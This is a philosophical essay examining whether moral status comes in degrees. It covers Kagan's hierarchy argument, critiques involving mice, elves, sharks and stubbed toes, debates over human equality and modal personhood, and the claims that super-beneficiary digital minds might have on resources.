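The choice of groups causes more trouble. If every individual is a separate group, Hong's view becomes ordinary prioritarianism, and if everyone belongs to one group, it becomes utilitarianism or whatever theory we use to add up welfare within a group. He suggests using groups that help to explain very large differences in welfare. This makes humans and digital minds two groups and rules out sorting people by the first letter of their surnames. But digital minds might differ as much from one another as they do from us. If they formed 99 groups, the logarithm would give each group an equal share, and humans would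 get 1 per cent instead of 50.

Splitting a group can also seem to increase value even when total welfare falls. Under the square root, a group with 1,000 units of welfare contributes 31.6, but two groups with 500 and 499 units contribute 44.7 between them. A government could apparently improve the world by oppressing bald people just enough to make them a separate group. Hong blocks this conclusion by denying that we can compare populations that contain different groups. He admits the drawback that oppressing bald people would then not make the world worse either.

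Hong leaves a full theory of groups for later work and says we should build it partly from our judgements about which divisions of resources are better. That is a reasonable way to make a theory consistent with what we already believe. But it is less useful for deciding between a share of 1 per cent and one of 50 per cent, because we would have to know which share was right before we could tell how many groups there were.

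## Does the gap between mice and people show that status comes in degrees?

Kagan's argument from mice to hierarchy starts from a division of resources and infers a theory from it, as Hong's search for the right groups does. Crummett separates the practical claim that we should spend a lot of money on mice from the claim that it is at all bad that mice are worse off than we are. Kagan finds both claims absurd, and his critics have answers to each.

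### A net or a cheese

Brouwer and van der Deijl deny that unitarians face the practical demand. They imagine having $10 to spend on either a malaria net for a person or an expensive cheese for a mouse. A prioritarian gives more weight to each unit of the mouse's welfare, but the person may gain many more units. Suppose again that a unit of welfare counts for 100 minus the recipient's level. If a mouse at 6 gains 1 unit from the cheese, that counts for about 94. If a person at 40 gains 5 units from the net, that counts for nearly 300. The cheese would be the better choice only if the net gave the person less than about 1.6 times as much welfare as the cheese gave the mouse.

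Brouwer and van der Deijl add that we often couldn't do much for mice. Mice can't tell us what they want, and we can't do much to lengthen their lives. Leaving cheese out might disturb their habitat, and making them safer might harm other animals. If people have no duty to do what they can't do, unitarianism demands less than Kagan suggests. They concede that the reply about larger gains may not work for sufficientarians, since even a contented mouse falls below a human standard of adequacy.

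Kagan can question the example because it compares one person with one mouse. Ten dollars would buy plain food for many mice, and on O'Brien's figures mice get far more welfare from food than people do. A malaria net might still be a better use of the money, but a restaurant meal for a comfortable person probably wouldn't. So a unitarian who gives priority to the worse off might have to give up many luxuries for mice that she knows how to look after.

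It is less clear that Kagan can complain about this. His first book, *The Limits of Morality*, defended consequentialism against the objection that it demands too much, so Brouwer and van der Deijl are surprised that he raises a similar objection to unitarianism. They think we may well have to do much more for animals than we do. Kagan's better answer is that this was never his main objection. Even if we could raise mice to our level without any sacrifice, he would deny that it had been unjust for them to be worse off.

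### Elves and sharks

Crummett shares that judgement but doesn't think it is evidence about status. In many fantasy stories, elves have minds much like ours and live many times as long. On Kagan's view, elves and humans would have roughly the same status. An egalitarian or a prioritarian would have to favour humans heavily, because a human who dies at eighty has had far less welfare than an elf who lives for centuries. But hardly anyone who enjoys these stories thinks that elves owe humans compensation. When a game such as *Dragon Age* depicts discrimination between elves and humans, players tend to react as they would to racism.

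An elven philosopher could apply Kagan's argument about mice to humans. Elves would be outraged if the poorest elves died at eighty, but they feel no duty to make up for the short lives of humans, so humans must have a lower status than elves. Few humans will accept this conclusion.

Crummett's explanation is that we care less about an inequality when nature causes it than when people do. If elves lived longer than humans only because society gave them what they needed for a long life and denied it to humans, the gap would seem unjust. Similarly, people object to the difference in life expectancy between Black and white Americans because racism causes it. They object much less to the difference between people with good genes and people with bad ones, though it may be larger. Kagan's example of very well-off men and very badly off women is probably persuasive partly because of real sexism.

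Egalitarians disagree about whether we are right to make this distinction. Luck egalitarians want to remove the effects of brute luck, meaning disadvantages that people did not choose. Nobody chooses to be born human rather than elven, so on this view the humans have a claim. Social egalitarians want a community without oppression, and they object to an unequal distribution only if it causes, expresses or results from an unjust social hierarchy. Elizabeth Anderson, who holds this view, recalls that Rawls was appalled by the film *Amadeus* because it sympathised with what he saw as the composer Salieri's envy of Mozart's greater talent. Salieri felt wronged, though he was no worse off than Mozart in income or position. Social egalitarians would object if elves used their long lives to amass wealth and dominate humans, but not to the long lives themselves.

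Kagan's argument faces a problem either way. If the social egalitarians are right, unitarians need not object to the gap between people and mice, because it has natural causes too. If the luck egalitarians are right, we are wrong to be untroubled by the elves, and we may be equally wrong about the mice. Kagan can hardly insist that our judgements about animals are more reliable, since he thinks our treatment of animals is a moral horror.

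He can answer the case as Crummett tells it, because elves and humans may be equally well off at any given moment, and then an egalitarian who looks at moments rather than whole lives has nothing to correct. A mouse, by contrast, is worse off than a person even at a given moment. But we can change the story so that elves have the same abilities as humans and a naturally more cheerful temperament. Elves are then better off at every moment, and it still seems odd to say that they owe us something for it.

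Kagan could also point out that we don't discount every natural disadvantage. Many people think that society owes help to someone born blind. Social egalitarians can say that she needs the help to take part in society as an equal, and Crummett admits that our judgements aren't always consistent. Still, the exception makes it harder to be sure that natural causes explain our reaction to the elves.

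Crummett also gives a more realistic example, the Greenland shark, which lives for 300 to 500 years. Little is known about its mind, so he supposes that it is about as sophisticated as a mouse's. If that is wrong, another pair of animals would do. A mouse lives for a year or two and probably spends more of its life afraid, so the shark may be hundreds of times as well off over its lifetime. A zookeeper could improve either the sharks' tank or the mice's enclosure, and the sharks would benefit much more. Few people would think she has a strong reason to choose the mice to make up for their short lives. Hierarchy can't explain why, because on Kagan's view the two animals have the same status.

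Kagan might say that both animals have such low status that we barely notice the mice's claim. Crummett replies that a mouse's agony seems quite serious even though the mouse has low status, so an enormous gap in lifespan should seem quite objectionable too.

Kagan could also appeal to sufficiency, since mice and sharks might both have adequate lives for beings of their status. But we seem to judge adequacy by how long a species normally lives. If a zoo's sharks died at two, we would think they had missed out on a decent life, but we don't think this about a mouse that dies at two. Elves would think it about an elf who died at eighty, but we don't think it about a person who dies at that age. Kagan bases the standard on psychological capacities, so beings with equal minds should have the same standard, and at least one judgement in each pair must be wrong. It would be a remarkable coincidence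 if the true standard suited the lifespans we are used to. Relying on sufficiency would also commit Kagan to one controversial principle, when he wanted an argument that works with any of the four.

### The emperor's point of view

Ouyang attacks the judgement about mice more directly. Even a kind emperor of ancient China would have found it absurd to give away most of what he had to make his subjects his equals. Slave owners and pharaohs would have felt the same. Ouyang draws on Anderson's work on how power distorts moral feeling by making people less compassionate and more arrogant, and by leading them to treat their subordinates as objects. Powerful people then mistake what benefits them for what is right.

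We have reason to expect this bias to be worse when the powerless are animals. We have more power over them than an emperor has over his subjects, and it is harder for us to tell what they feel. They also can't correct us, as subjects can correct an emperor by petitioning him or revolting. People often learn the difference between what they want and what is right when others blame them for getting it wrong. Hens can't blame us, and the people who speak for them have a harder task.

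Ouyang argues that we can't treat the apparent absurdity of transferring resources to animals on a large scale as good evidence against doing it. He personally thinks we should make the transfer, but he does not argue for that conclusion, which would need separate support.

Kagan could reply that the emperor was wrong because his subjects really were his equals, and that nobody has yet shown that mice are ours. This is fair, but the absurdity we see in the transfer is still weak evidence that we don't owe it if we would find it absurd either way.

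A better reply is that power can't be the whole explanation. Human readers don't side with short-lived humans against elves, and nobody has much of a stake in whether a zookeeper helps mice or sharks. People seem untroubled by natural gaps between species even when those gaps don't favor them. But this only returns us to Crummett's explanation, which doesn't involve status either.

Kagan already thinks we badly underrate animals, so he might propose correcting the error by giving them more weight than seems natural. Sebo (2019), reviewing Kagan's *How to Count Animals, more or less*, doubts that this would be enough, because the same bias would affect our sense of how much weight to add. He also thinks we misjudge what animals are capable of. When an animal seems to have little happiness or autonomy, we tend to attribute this to its nature and overlook its living conditions. Sebo would therefore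 rely more on general principles, such as equal consideration of interests, and less on judgements about cases. He believes that the gap in status between a human and a fish would close completely once we had corrected for all our biases.

Kagan could answer that we also accept principles partly because they fit our judgements about cases. Singer's principle gets much of its appeal from examples like his imaginary society that enslaves people with low test scores. But our judgement in that example goes against people with power, so we have less reason to suspect that it serves our own interests.

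### Toothaches and stubbed toes

In Kagan's simpler case for hierarchy, a person and an animal have the same amount of welfare at stake, and the argument doesn't depend on who is worse off. In a version adapted from the philosopher Jean Kazez, a human and a mouse have equally painful toothaches, and Kagan thinks relieving the human's is more important.

Lloyd (2021), in *Moral status, luck, and modal capacities*, agrees that the human's toothache almost certainly matters more, but denies that the same amount of welfare is at stake. People make friends, acquire knowledge and express themselves in ways that mice cannot, and it is hard to do any of this well with a toothache. The human therefore loses more than the mouse, even if the pain is no worse.

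To remove these effects, Lloyd imagines a human and a dog who stub their toes equally painfully. The human is walking along doing nothing in particular. Neither expects the pain, it soon fades, and both forget it immediately. Lloyd finds the two pains equally important, and he would rather prevent the dog's if it were slightly worse.

Kagan had written that he could not construct a case in which we can be certain that the person and the animal have the same amount at stake. When Lloyd first described the toes to him, Kagan agreed that the human's pain mattered no more than the animal's. He later told Lloyd that he was inclined to think it mattered more, though he felt this less strongly than he did about the toothaches. If status multiplied the badness of every pain by the same factor, we might expect him to feel equally strongly about both. His weaker reaction to the toes is some evidence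 that the effects on the rest of the human's life were influencing him.

It is only weak evidence, because status might matter less when little is at stake. Lloyd himself describes two hierarchical views on which it would. On one, status makes no difference to harms below a certain severity, so stubbed toes count equally and serious injuries don't. On the other, the badness of a pain is

(1 + ε)^(*m*·*h*),

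where *h* is how much it hurts, *m* depends on the status of whoever has it, and ε (epsilon) is a small positive number. Suppose ε is 0.01, and *m* is 10 for the human and 1 for the dog. A pain of 1 then has a badness of about 1.10 for the human and 1.01 for the dog, which is nearly equal. A pain of 50 has a badness of about 145 for the human and 1.6 for the dog.

The formula fits Lloyd's feeling that the stubbed toes are about equally bad, but not his preference for helping the dog if its pain were slightly worse. It always ranks pains by *m* times *h*, so the dog's toe would have to hurt more than ten times as much before the dog came first. A hierarchy theorist who wants to accept both of Lloyd's reactions has to hold that status matters only above a minimum severity, and explain why it begins to matter there.

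A more severe pain without any later effects would be a better test. Brouwer and van der Deijl describe a villain who forces us to divide a fixed amount of pain between a human and an animal, both of whom will forget it straight afterwards. They can't see why it should matter that the human can appreciate the fine arts. If someone would still spare the human, even if the pain were agonising, differences in welfare don't easily explain that judgement, though bias might. Lloyd notes that he finds it harder to imagine being a dog than being another human, and that this may be due more to his powers of empathy than to anything about dogs.

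### Counting a capacity twice

The villain's case also raises the complaint that Kagan's theory counts the same mental abilities more than once. Suppose a woman would lose 100 units of welfare in a fire and a mouse would lose 1, because her abilities make a much richer life possible. A unitarian counts her loss as 100 times as important. If the mouse has a status of 0.1, Kagan counts it as 1,000 times as important, and he bases the extra factor of ten largely on the same abilities. Brouwer and van der Deijl think this is unfair as well as unnecessary, since the abilities already affect how much the woman stands to lose. They add that Kagan's theory of rights uses status again to set the threshold for harming a being. In the villain's case, the abilities don't affect how much welfare is at stake, so it is hard to see why they should matter at all.

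In his report for Rethink Priorities, Jason Schukraft suggests in reply that status could depend on particular features, such as autonomy or self-awareness, that also affect how well a life can go. He prefers this to the view that capacity for welfare itself determines status, which does look like double counting, because a life would gain extra value merely for being valuable already. Kagan sometimes seems to welcome the overlap between what determines status and what affects welfare, as when he writes that more advanced capacities bring a higher status "grounded in the possession of those very capacities".

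One fact can properly matter twice if there is a separate reason each time. A child's youth means that she would lose more years by dying, and also that adults owe her special protection. For status, Kagan likewise needs a separate reason why a feature that gives an animal nothing more to gain or lose should make the animal's pain count for more.

Kagan's best candidate is agency, because respecting an agent's will is different from making the agent's life go well. Brouwer and van der Deijl object that agency matters only if the agent feels something. Kagan imagines robots from another planet that show deep concern for their offspring but are not sentient, and he thinks this concern is enough to make them count morally. His critics suspect that anyone moved by the robots' pleas has been misled by their behaviour. On their view, wanting something matters because there is something it is like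 to want it, even if the wanting is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. If sentience in this broad sense is the only basis of moral standing, Kagan has to explain why better agency should raise a being's status.

Kagan could concede the point about robots and still say that agency raises the status of beings that can feel. He already treats unrealised potential this way. As Ouyang explains, potential can raise the status of a baby that has standing on other grounds, but can't give standing to something that has none. The concession would weaken Kagan's abstract argument for hierarchy, though, because he begins it with the thought that the features underlying moral *standing* come in degrees, and agency would no longer be one of those features.

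Respect for an agent's will seems a better reason to give the agent stronger rights than to give extra weight to the agent's headaches. Lloyd grants that many people's judgements support hierarchy about rights more firmly. They would refuse to take one healthy person's organs without her permission to save five other people, but would allow taking one rabbit's organs to save five other rabbits. A natural explanation is that rights protect people's ability to run their own lives, and rabbits have much less of this ability. Lloyd still rejects hierarchy about rights because of what it implies for humans with severe cognitive impairments. Even if he is wrong, a stronger right against being cut up does not obviously entitle someone to a larger share of unowned land or sunlight.

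### What would settle the dispute

Rejecting the argument from distribution would not refute hierarchy, because Kagan could still presume that beings with more of the relevant features count for more unless something special prevents it. Schukraft's report for Rethink Priorities compares this with voting. Age comes in degrees, and there are good reasons to require voters to be 18, but it doesn't follow that older people should have more votes. Kagan can reply that something special does prevent it in this case, since we have reasons to want political equality among adults. The unitarian would then need a similar explanation for pain. The obvious one is that pain is bad because of how it feels, so a being's other talents affect how bad its pain is only if they make the pain feel worse.

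Accepting Kagan's judgement about mice would not be enough to establish hierarchy either. The philosopher Tatjana Višak also finds it implausible that we should favour animals that are doing about as well as they can, but she blames theories of welfare on which humans are so much better off than animals. In her view, a dog or squirrel that is as well off as it can be is faring just as well as a human who is as well off as she can be. This removes the supposed inequality without giving anyone a lower status. Kagan can answer that Višak's view also makes it harder for a unitarian to explain why we should save the woman from the fire rather than the mouse.

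Two questions could be answered without relying on our judgements about mice and people. The first is whether natural inequalities matter in themselves, which luck egalitarians and social egalitarians can debate by considering only humans. If they don't, the argument from distribution fails, however sure we are that mice have no claim to our resources. The second is whether status affects the weight of a pain when no human is involved. Suppose an elephant and a mouse are in equally severe pain, both will forget it immediately, and we can help only one of them. Kagan's view implies that we should help the elephant, while unitarians would toss a coin. We have no stake in the outcome, though we may find it easier to sympathise with the elephant. If someone could explain why the elephant's greater abilities make its pain matter more, without appealing to anything else it stands to lose, that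 would support hierarchy in a way the argument about mice does not.

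## Would degrees of status justify unequal shares among human beings?

If an elephant's greater abilities make its pain count for more than a mouse's, a brilliant person's pain might also count for more than a slow person's. The brilliant person might then have a claim to more land or money as well. The argument for this has three premises:

- The more a being has of the capacities that give it moral standing, the higher its moral status.
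- Some humans have more of these capacities than others.
- Other things being equal, a being with a higher status has a claim to a larger share of resources.

People differ in their capacities. Kagan presumes that status rises with capacity, and his adjusted principles of distribution give more to beings of higher status. Suppose two people would benefit equally from 100 hectares of land, and we divide it in proportion to their status. If their statuses are 1 and 0.99, they get about 50.3 and 49.7 hectares, but if their statuses are 1 and 0.2, they get about 83 and 17.

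Some people have much more to fear from this argument than others. Ordinary adults vary in memory, foresight and self-control, but not enormously. Some humans have cognitive impairments so severe that their mental capacities resemble a dog's. Newborn babies also have very limited capacities, but most will develop greater ones as they grow up. A reply that protects one of these groups may not protect the others.

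### Small differences among ordinary adults

Kagan calls the difficulty about ordinary adults "the problem of normal variation". He replies that the differences among these adults are trivial compared with the difference between a fly and a person, so we may be justified in ignoring them. He is mostly content with this reply but knows that many people won't be. As Ouyang points out, Kagan concedes in his book that most people would reject any difference in status among ordinary adults, even one with no practical effect.

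A tiny difference in status could also have a large practical effect. We can split 100 hectares almost evenly, but a donated kidney has to go to one patient. If two patients would gain the same amount of welfare from it, a rule that maximised status-adjusted welfare would choose a patient with a status of 1 over a patient with a status of 0.99. A hospital that broke every tie this way would never choose the less capable patient, who could reasonably complain that the difference was not being ignored.

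### Half a dozen levels

Kagan has a more ambitious reply, which makes ordinary adults exactly equal. It relies on "practical realism", his name for the view that we should choose moral rules to suit agents with the limited knowledge and motivation that people actually have. Harming an innocent person might occasionally do slightly more good than leaving her alone, but people are bad at recognising these occasions. A simple rule against harming the innocent therefore works better than telling everyone to calculate. Kagan thinks the same is true of rules about status. The more levels there were, the more often we would put a being on the wrong one. He expects the best rules to have about half a dozen levels at most, and offers this illustration:

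1. Persons, including all ordinary adult humans
2. Great apes, dolphins, whales and squid
3. Dogs, pigs and parrots
4. Rabbits, cows and squirrels
5. Fish, reptiles and most birds
6. Insects and spiders

We would normally place an animal by its species or a broader biological group, since we can't test every animal. We would make exceptions for obvious cases like the talking retriever or a snake with the mind of a cat. Kagan says he knows too little about animals to insist on these divisions, and that the right number of levels is partly an empirical question. But he thinks that even with two or three times as many levels, all ordinary human adults would almost certainly share one.

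On some threshold views, status rises steadily through the animal kingdom and levels off just where humans happen to be, which looks suspicious. Kagan's proposal avoids this because small differences among dogs or among fish don't affect status either. He also means that people really are equal in status. As Ouyang explains, the rules that suit us determine what people's status is, so there is no finer ranking that we are ignoring.

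Kagan admits that if we were bad enough at comparing minds, practical realism would lead to a single level of status, which is unitarianism. He thinks this is too pessimistic, because we can surely tell persons from other animals. But he postpones showing how a theory such as rule consequentialism would produce a hierarchy at all.

### If we could measure people better

If human beings have equal status only because we can't measure the differences between them, finer measurement might end that equality. Ouyang imagines an alien who can distinguish more than 100,000 levels of status. It gives one man, Peter, a status of 1.1 and another, Luka, a status of 1, because Peter's capacities are slightly better. A doctor can save only one of them. Luka's remaining life would contain 1.05 units of welfare and Peter's would contain 1. On the human scale the two men have the same status, so the doctor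 should save Luka. On the alien's scale Peter's welfare counts for 1.1 and Luka's for 1.05, so the doctor should save Peter. If practical realism makes both scales literally true, both recommendations are right, which Ouyang finds implausible.

A rule consequentialist might accept that different rules suit different communities, and say that human doctors should follow the human ones. This removes the contradiction, but it makes Peter's status depend partly on who is judging him. That fits awkwardly with Kagan's starting point, which bases status on a being's own capacities.

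Future humans might become like the alien if brain scans or psychological tests could rank adults reliably and we could keep track of the results. Under practical realism, we might then need finer levels of status. Ouyang concludes that Kagan has postponed the problem of normal variation without solving it.

Kagan could rely more on the limits of our motivation, which may remain even if we overcome the limits of our knowledge. The people who designed and ran the tests would want to benefit from them, and people with a high rank have often used it as an excuse for exploiting those below. Requiring officials to grade everyone could do great harm even if the grades were accurate. We would therefore have a reason to treat all adults as having the same status even if we had better tests. This argument won't satisfy anyone who believes that humans would still be equals if the judges were perfectly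 fair.

### Humans who could have been persons

Practical realism gives less protection to people with severe cognitive impairments, because nobody needs a precise test to notice such an impairment. Lloyd points out that the difference in capacity is not negligible. Kagan's main answer is modal personhood. A modal person is not a person but could have been one. If a car accident left Tom unable to reason or plan, he would be a modal person because he could have had an ordinary adult's capacities today. Kagan thinks this raises Tom's status above that of an animal with a similar mind. When he introduced the idea in *What's Wrong with Speciesism* (2016), he said he was not confident that it could be adequately defended.

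An individual who could have been a person has modal personhood, which comes in degrees. The less history would have had to change for them to be a person, the more modal personhood raises their status. A dog could have been a person only in a world with extraordinary technology, so modal personhood adds almost nothing to its status.

Kagan doesn't say exactly where impaired humans belong. They might share a level with great apes and dolphins, or those with a reasonable degree of agency might rank above those with hardly any. He adds that we are poor at judging borderline cases and may be incapable of treating impaired humans as no better than animals. The best rules might therefore give everyone except the most extremely impaired the same status as ordinary adults. But he accepts that some humans would have a lower status. If resources were divided by status, these humans would get less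 unless their needs gave them another claim to resources.

Lloyd argues that everyone who ranks humans above animals faces a dilemma. If status depends on the capacities a being actually has, severely impaired humans rank with dogs or cows. Most people find this unacceptable. They think, for example, that killing an impaired human to save several others with her organs is as wrong as killing anyone else for theirs. If status depends on something more remote, such as a being's species or what it might have been, impaired humans can keep their rank, but it is hard to see why these remote facts should matter so much.

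To show the problem with basing moral status on species, Lloyd imagines using gene editing to split humanity into two groups that cannot interbreed. By coincidence, all the children in one group are then born with a severe impairment that only a few in the other group have. If status depended on what is typical of a species, the impaired children in the first group would count for less than equally impaired children in the second. Kagan's theory avoids this result because the children in both groups could have been persons.

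The most promising explanation Lloyd can find for why that should matter is that bad luck should not deprive anyone of her status. Against this, he compares two poor children, one whose parents lost a fortune on the stock market just before she was born and one whose family has been poor for generations. The first child came much closer to being rich, but she has no better claim to help. Missing something narrowly may feel worse because we regret it more, but someone who felt no regret would be no worse off for having come close. Kagan also says that *good* luck doesn't lower status. A dog born with a human intellect through a genetic fluke would have our status, even though it could easily have been an ordinary dog. The appeal to luck doesn't explain why only bad luck should be corrected.

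DeGrazia (2016) makes a similar objection in *Modal Personhood and Moral Status*, using an example from American football. Fans may be especially upset when a kick bounces off the goalpost, but the team gets no points for nearly scoring. Likewise, we may regret that someone narrowly missed becoming a person without thinking that this affects her status.

### Babies and potential

Healthy newborns make modal personhood harder to defend. Kagan originally confined the category to beings that could have been persons but can no longer become persons. McMahan observes in *On 'Modal Personism'* that, under this definition, an infant born without most of its brain would be a modal person, while a healthy newborn would not. He finds it impossible to believe that the first infant has the higher status.

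Kagan can avoid this by giving weight to potential, as he does in his book. But a foetus late in pregnancy may be closer to becoming a person than a severely impaired adult is to having been one. McMahan points out that late abortion might then be more objectionable than killing the adult, which most people would find very hard to accept. Giving weight to potential could also raise the status of dogs. If inserting some genes could turn a dog into a person over several years, ordinary dogs would have the potential to be persons too.

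Unitarians avoid this problem by giving the same status to every being that can feel or act. On this view, an infant born without a cerebrum would have no status, because it cannot be conscious. Lloyd accepts this and thinks it troubles fewer people than giving a low status to impaired humans who can feel.

Infancy is an easier case than lifelong impairment, since everyone who grows up was once a baby. An essay on the philosopher Jeremy Waldron in The New York Review of Books says that we can justify treating children differently only by a principle that applies equally to everyone. A rule that gives babies no land of their own until they are adults could meet this test, because each person would spend the same number of years without land. But someone denied land because of a lifelong impairment would never receive it. In *What Does It Mean to Be Moral Equals?*, Floris and Spotorno (2024)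 go further and deny that adults and children are always equals. They think a child's status is sometimes higher than an adult's and sometimes lower, depending on the interest at stake. So a baby might have a stronger claim to care and a weaker one to control over property.

### What makes humans equal?

The difficulty extends well beyond Kagan. Arneson (1999), in *What, If Anything, Renders All Humans Morally Equal?*, calls it the "Singer Problem", because Peter Singer raised it against people who rank humans above animals for their intelligence. They need a principle that ranks humans above animals because humans have greater cognitive capacities, but gives all persons the same status even though those capacities vary from person to person. Arneson compares them to someone who thinks that height determines status and that everyone over six feet tall is a first-class citizen. If being taller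 is better, someone seven feet tall should apparently rank above someone barely over six feet.

A blurred line would let us say that beings near the border have indeterminate status, but it wouldn't explain why differences stop mattering higher up. Arneson therefore considers features that a being simply has or lacks. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt proposed that persons are distinguished by wanting some of their desires, rather than others, to move them to act. Arneson imagines deer that briefly feel revulsion at their own desire to graze and want it to stop. It would be absurd to count these deer as persons but not other deer that are otherwise identical.

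Kant offers a more serious candidate, the freedom to set one's own ends and to govern one's choices by morality. Someone with modest aims can be as free to choose them as someone with grand ones. But people differ in how well they can work out what morality requires and how steadily they act on it. Arneson raises this objection to Rawls's use of the sense of justice, and it seems to apply here too.

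Lipshitz defends the search for an all-or-nothing feature. Sceptics say that a basis for equality must be something that could have varied among humans but happens not to. He argues that none of the reasons for this demand succeeds. If he is right, we can base equality on a feature that doesn't come in degrees. The feature would still have to be important enough to explain equal status, and believers in human superiority would need one that pigs lack.

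Arneson returns to the question in *Basic equality, substantive equality, consequentialism, and priority*, where he says the difficulty is "plain as day". If he counts for more than his cat because he is a better rational agent, Einstein and Mother Teresa should perhaps count for more than he does. He has no adequate answer, but thinks we should keep believing that all persons are equal because the claim is overwhelmingly plausible. That is sensible, since we are often surer of a moral claim than of any explanation for it. A unitarian can explain why all persons are equal, but does so by giving up the claim that Arneson counts for more than his cat.

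### Several capacities, or a commitment

Waldron has defended human equality at length. In *What Makes Us Equal?*, he distinguishes basic equality, the equality of people's worth and dignity, from equality in things like income. In *One Another's Equals*, he denies that any single characteristic makes us equal and suggests a set of overlapping range properties instead (quoted in Standpoint 2017). On his account, people have moral and personal lives to lead, and they use their reason in leading them.

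The reviewer in Standpoint doubts that capacities which each fail as a basis for equality will succeed together. Combining them does make it harder to rank two people when one reasons better and the other is kinder, but it doesn't protect someone who has less of every capacity. According to a review in Commonweal, Waldron acknowledges that his argument makes it difficult to include the profoundly disabled.

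More recent writers disagree about whether range properties can work. Floris (2023), in *Contingency, arbitrariness, and the basis of moral equality*, discusses the difficulty as the "variations objection". One reply is that differences above the threshold are contingent and so cannot affect status. But being above the threshold is equally contingent, and that is supposed to matter a great deal. Kirby (2024) argues that the approach must fail. A paper for the 2026 conference of the Australasian Association of Philosophy similarly argues that nobody has explained why the threshold matters and that defenders of range properties must therefore accept degrees of status.

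Some philosophers have stopped looking for a property that makes people equal. As Attinger (2023) explains, Anne Phillips argues in *Unconditional Equals* that people make equality happen by refusing to be treated as inferiors. She calls equality "a commitment and a claim". Sagar, in *Basic Equality*, thinks that we believe in equality because we already treat one another as equals, and that history and psychology can help to explain this practice. Variation in people's abilities isn't a problem for these accounts, because a forgetful person can claim equality as well as anyone. But animals and people who can't make claims depend on others to make claims for them. A commitment also gives people who don't share it little reason to change. The usual argument for the commitment is that denying equality has led to terrible evils. The AAP paper objects that this argument depends on what people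 happen to do with the denial.

Unequal shares could also weaken the commitment to equal status. Waldron warns that as economic inequality grows and birth becomes destiny, people may begin to think of the poor as less than fully human. He gives the example of Americans who have served prison sentences, who struggle to find work and in many states can never vote again. Those who defend such treatment still say that everyone has equal dignity, but Waldron wonders at what point this becomes lip service. So even if equal status doesn't require equal shares, it gives us a reason to keep shares from becoming too unequal.

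### Unequal shares without unequal status

Some theories give disabled people smaller shares even though they give everyone the same status.

In Sen's example, a disabled person gets half as much welfare as a "pleasure-wizard" from any given income. Suppose they have 100 units of income between them and welfare rises with the square root of income.

| Rule | Disabled person's income | Pleasure-wizard's income | Disabled person's welfare | Pleasure-wizard's welfare |
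|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greatest total welfare | 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 17.9 |
| Equal incomes | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| Equal welfare | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 8.9 |

A utilitarian gives the disabled person a quarter of what the pleasure-wizard gets, because the disabled person converts resources into welfare less efficiently. If the two were equally efficient but the disabled person had half the status, maximising status-adjusted welfare would produce the same division. So a unitarian utilitarian cannot object to hierarchy merely because it would give some disabled people less.

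Priority to the worse off affects the two cases differently. When the strength of priority is η = 2, the disabled person who is half as efficient gets about 61 units. An equally efficient person with half the status gets only about 39 units if status multiplies the value of a benefit. Strong priority can give someone a larger share because they are less efficient, but never because they have lower status.

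Sen allows that a disabled person may have less welfare overall but gain more from extra income, for instance because it would buy a wheelchair. A utilitarian would then favour him, but Sen objects that nothing in utilitarianism guarantees this. Arneson similarly distinguishes two effects of an impairment. It may reduce the good that a resource does, but it may also leave someone worse off and so make each benefit more important. If a holiday in Bermuda would do a person with schizophrenia as much good as it would do someone whose life is already going well, Arneson would give it to the first person.

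A person's level of welfare may not reflect a disability. Sen imagines a disabled person with a jolly disposition who is as happy as everyone else. Even a rule that equalises welfare would give him nothing extra, although he can't do many things that other people can. Sen therefore proposes equality of basic capabilities, such as being able to move about, which would give him a claim to a wheelchair however cheerful he was.

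Other theories can favour the gifted without giving them a higher status. Arneson points out that on Singer's principle of equal consideration, a genius with richer interests could have a claim to better treatment than an average person, just as a human can have a claim to better treatment than a baboon. Lloyd accepts that a consequentialist will usually give priority to people with more at stake, even when that puts impaired people second. He suggests that unitarians who dislike this could ignore differences in welfare below a certain size.

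Judging people by their native potential, as McMahan does, can have stranger results. Arneson imagines three young adults. The first is poor and has little talent. The second is poor but clever and charming. The third is rich and was brilliant until an accident left her with ordinary abilities, though she can still expect as good a life as the second. Since she has fallen furthest below her potential, she is the most unfortunate on McMahan's account, and justice would require taxing the other two to help her. Arneson calls this result "crazy, or at least highly counterintuitive".

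### Which premise to give up

Someone who rejects larger shares for more capable people can deny that status keeps rising with capacity. Unitarians deny this for every being with moral standing. Kagan denies it for ordinary adults, as long as the best rules for creatures like us have only a few levels of status. To give the most severely impaired humans equal status too, he would have to rely on what they could have been or on what we can bring ourselves to do to them, and neither seems to be the right reason.

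One could also accept degrees of status but deny that they affect shares. Higher status might bring only stronger rights against harm, for example. But Kagan can't easily say this. He needs status to affect shares in order to explain why mice have no claim to our expensive cheese, and if it affects the shares of mice, he would have to explain why it doesn't affect ours. He therefore has to keep humans on the same level.

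Neither reply helps Sen's disabled person, because his smaller share under utilitarianism never depended on his status. To protect him, we have to reject the rule that resources should go wherever they produce the most welfare.

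## Would digital minds be owed almost everything?

Shulman and Bostrom argue that advanced technology could produce digital minds that get far more welfare than we do from the same resources, and that these minds might have overriding claims to those resources. Compared with them, every human might be in the position of Sen's disabled person, who gets less because he turns resources into welfare less efficiently. Shulman and Bostrom think this is also a problem for people who reject utilitarianism, who may still believe in equal state benefits or equal votes, because those principles could also leave humans with very little.

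### Gaining more and counting for more

Super-beneficiaries get more welfare than humans from the same resources, while super-patients have a higher moral status. Suppose a unit of energy gives a human 1 unit of welfare and gives a super-beneficiary of equal status 10 units. A super-patient might get only 1 unit from it, but if its status is ten times a human's, a rule that maximises status-adjusted welfare will treat it exactly like the super-beneficiary. For a being that was both, the same energy would produce 100 units of status-adjusted welfare.

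Someone who denies that super-patients are possible, as Buchanan is inclined to, must still decide what to do about super-beneficiaries. Shulman and Bostrom therefore concentrate on super-beneficiaries, which requires them to assume only that a digital mind could have at least the same moral status as a human. This is less controversial than assuming it could have a higher one.

### Nine routes to more welfare

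Shulman and Bostrom list nine ways in which digital minds could get more welfare from resources than humans do. Several depend on a particular theory of what welfare is.

| Route | How digital minds might differ from us | Theory of welfare it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Reproductive capacity | They can copy themselves almost at once | Any that applies to digital minds |
| Cost of living | They need no food, housing or medicine | Any that applies to digital minds |
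| Subjective speed | They fit many years of experience into one calendar year | Any on which experienced time matters, not clock time |
| Hedonic skew | They spend more of their time happy, without boredom or much pain | Any that counts pleasure |
| Hedonic range | They feel pleasures more intense than any human's | Any that counts pleasure |
| Inexpensive preferences | They want things that are easy to provide | Preference satisfaction |
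| Preference strength | They want things more strongly than any human does | Preference satisfaction, with a way to compare strength between minds |
| Objective goods and flourishing | They have deeper friendships, greater achievements or more virtue | A list of objective goods, or an Aristotelian view of flourishing |
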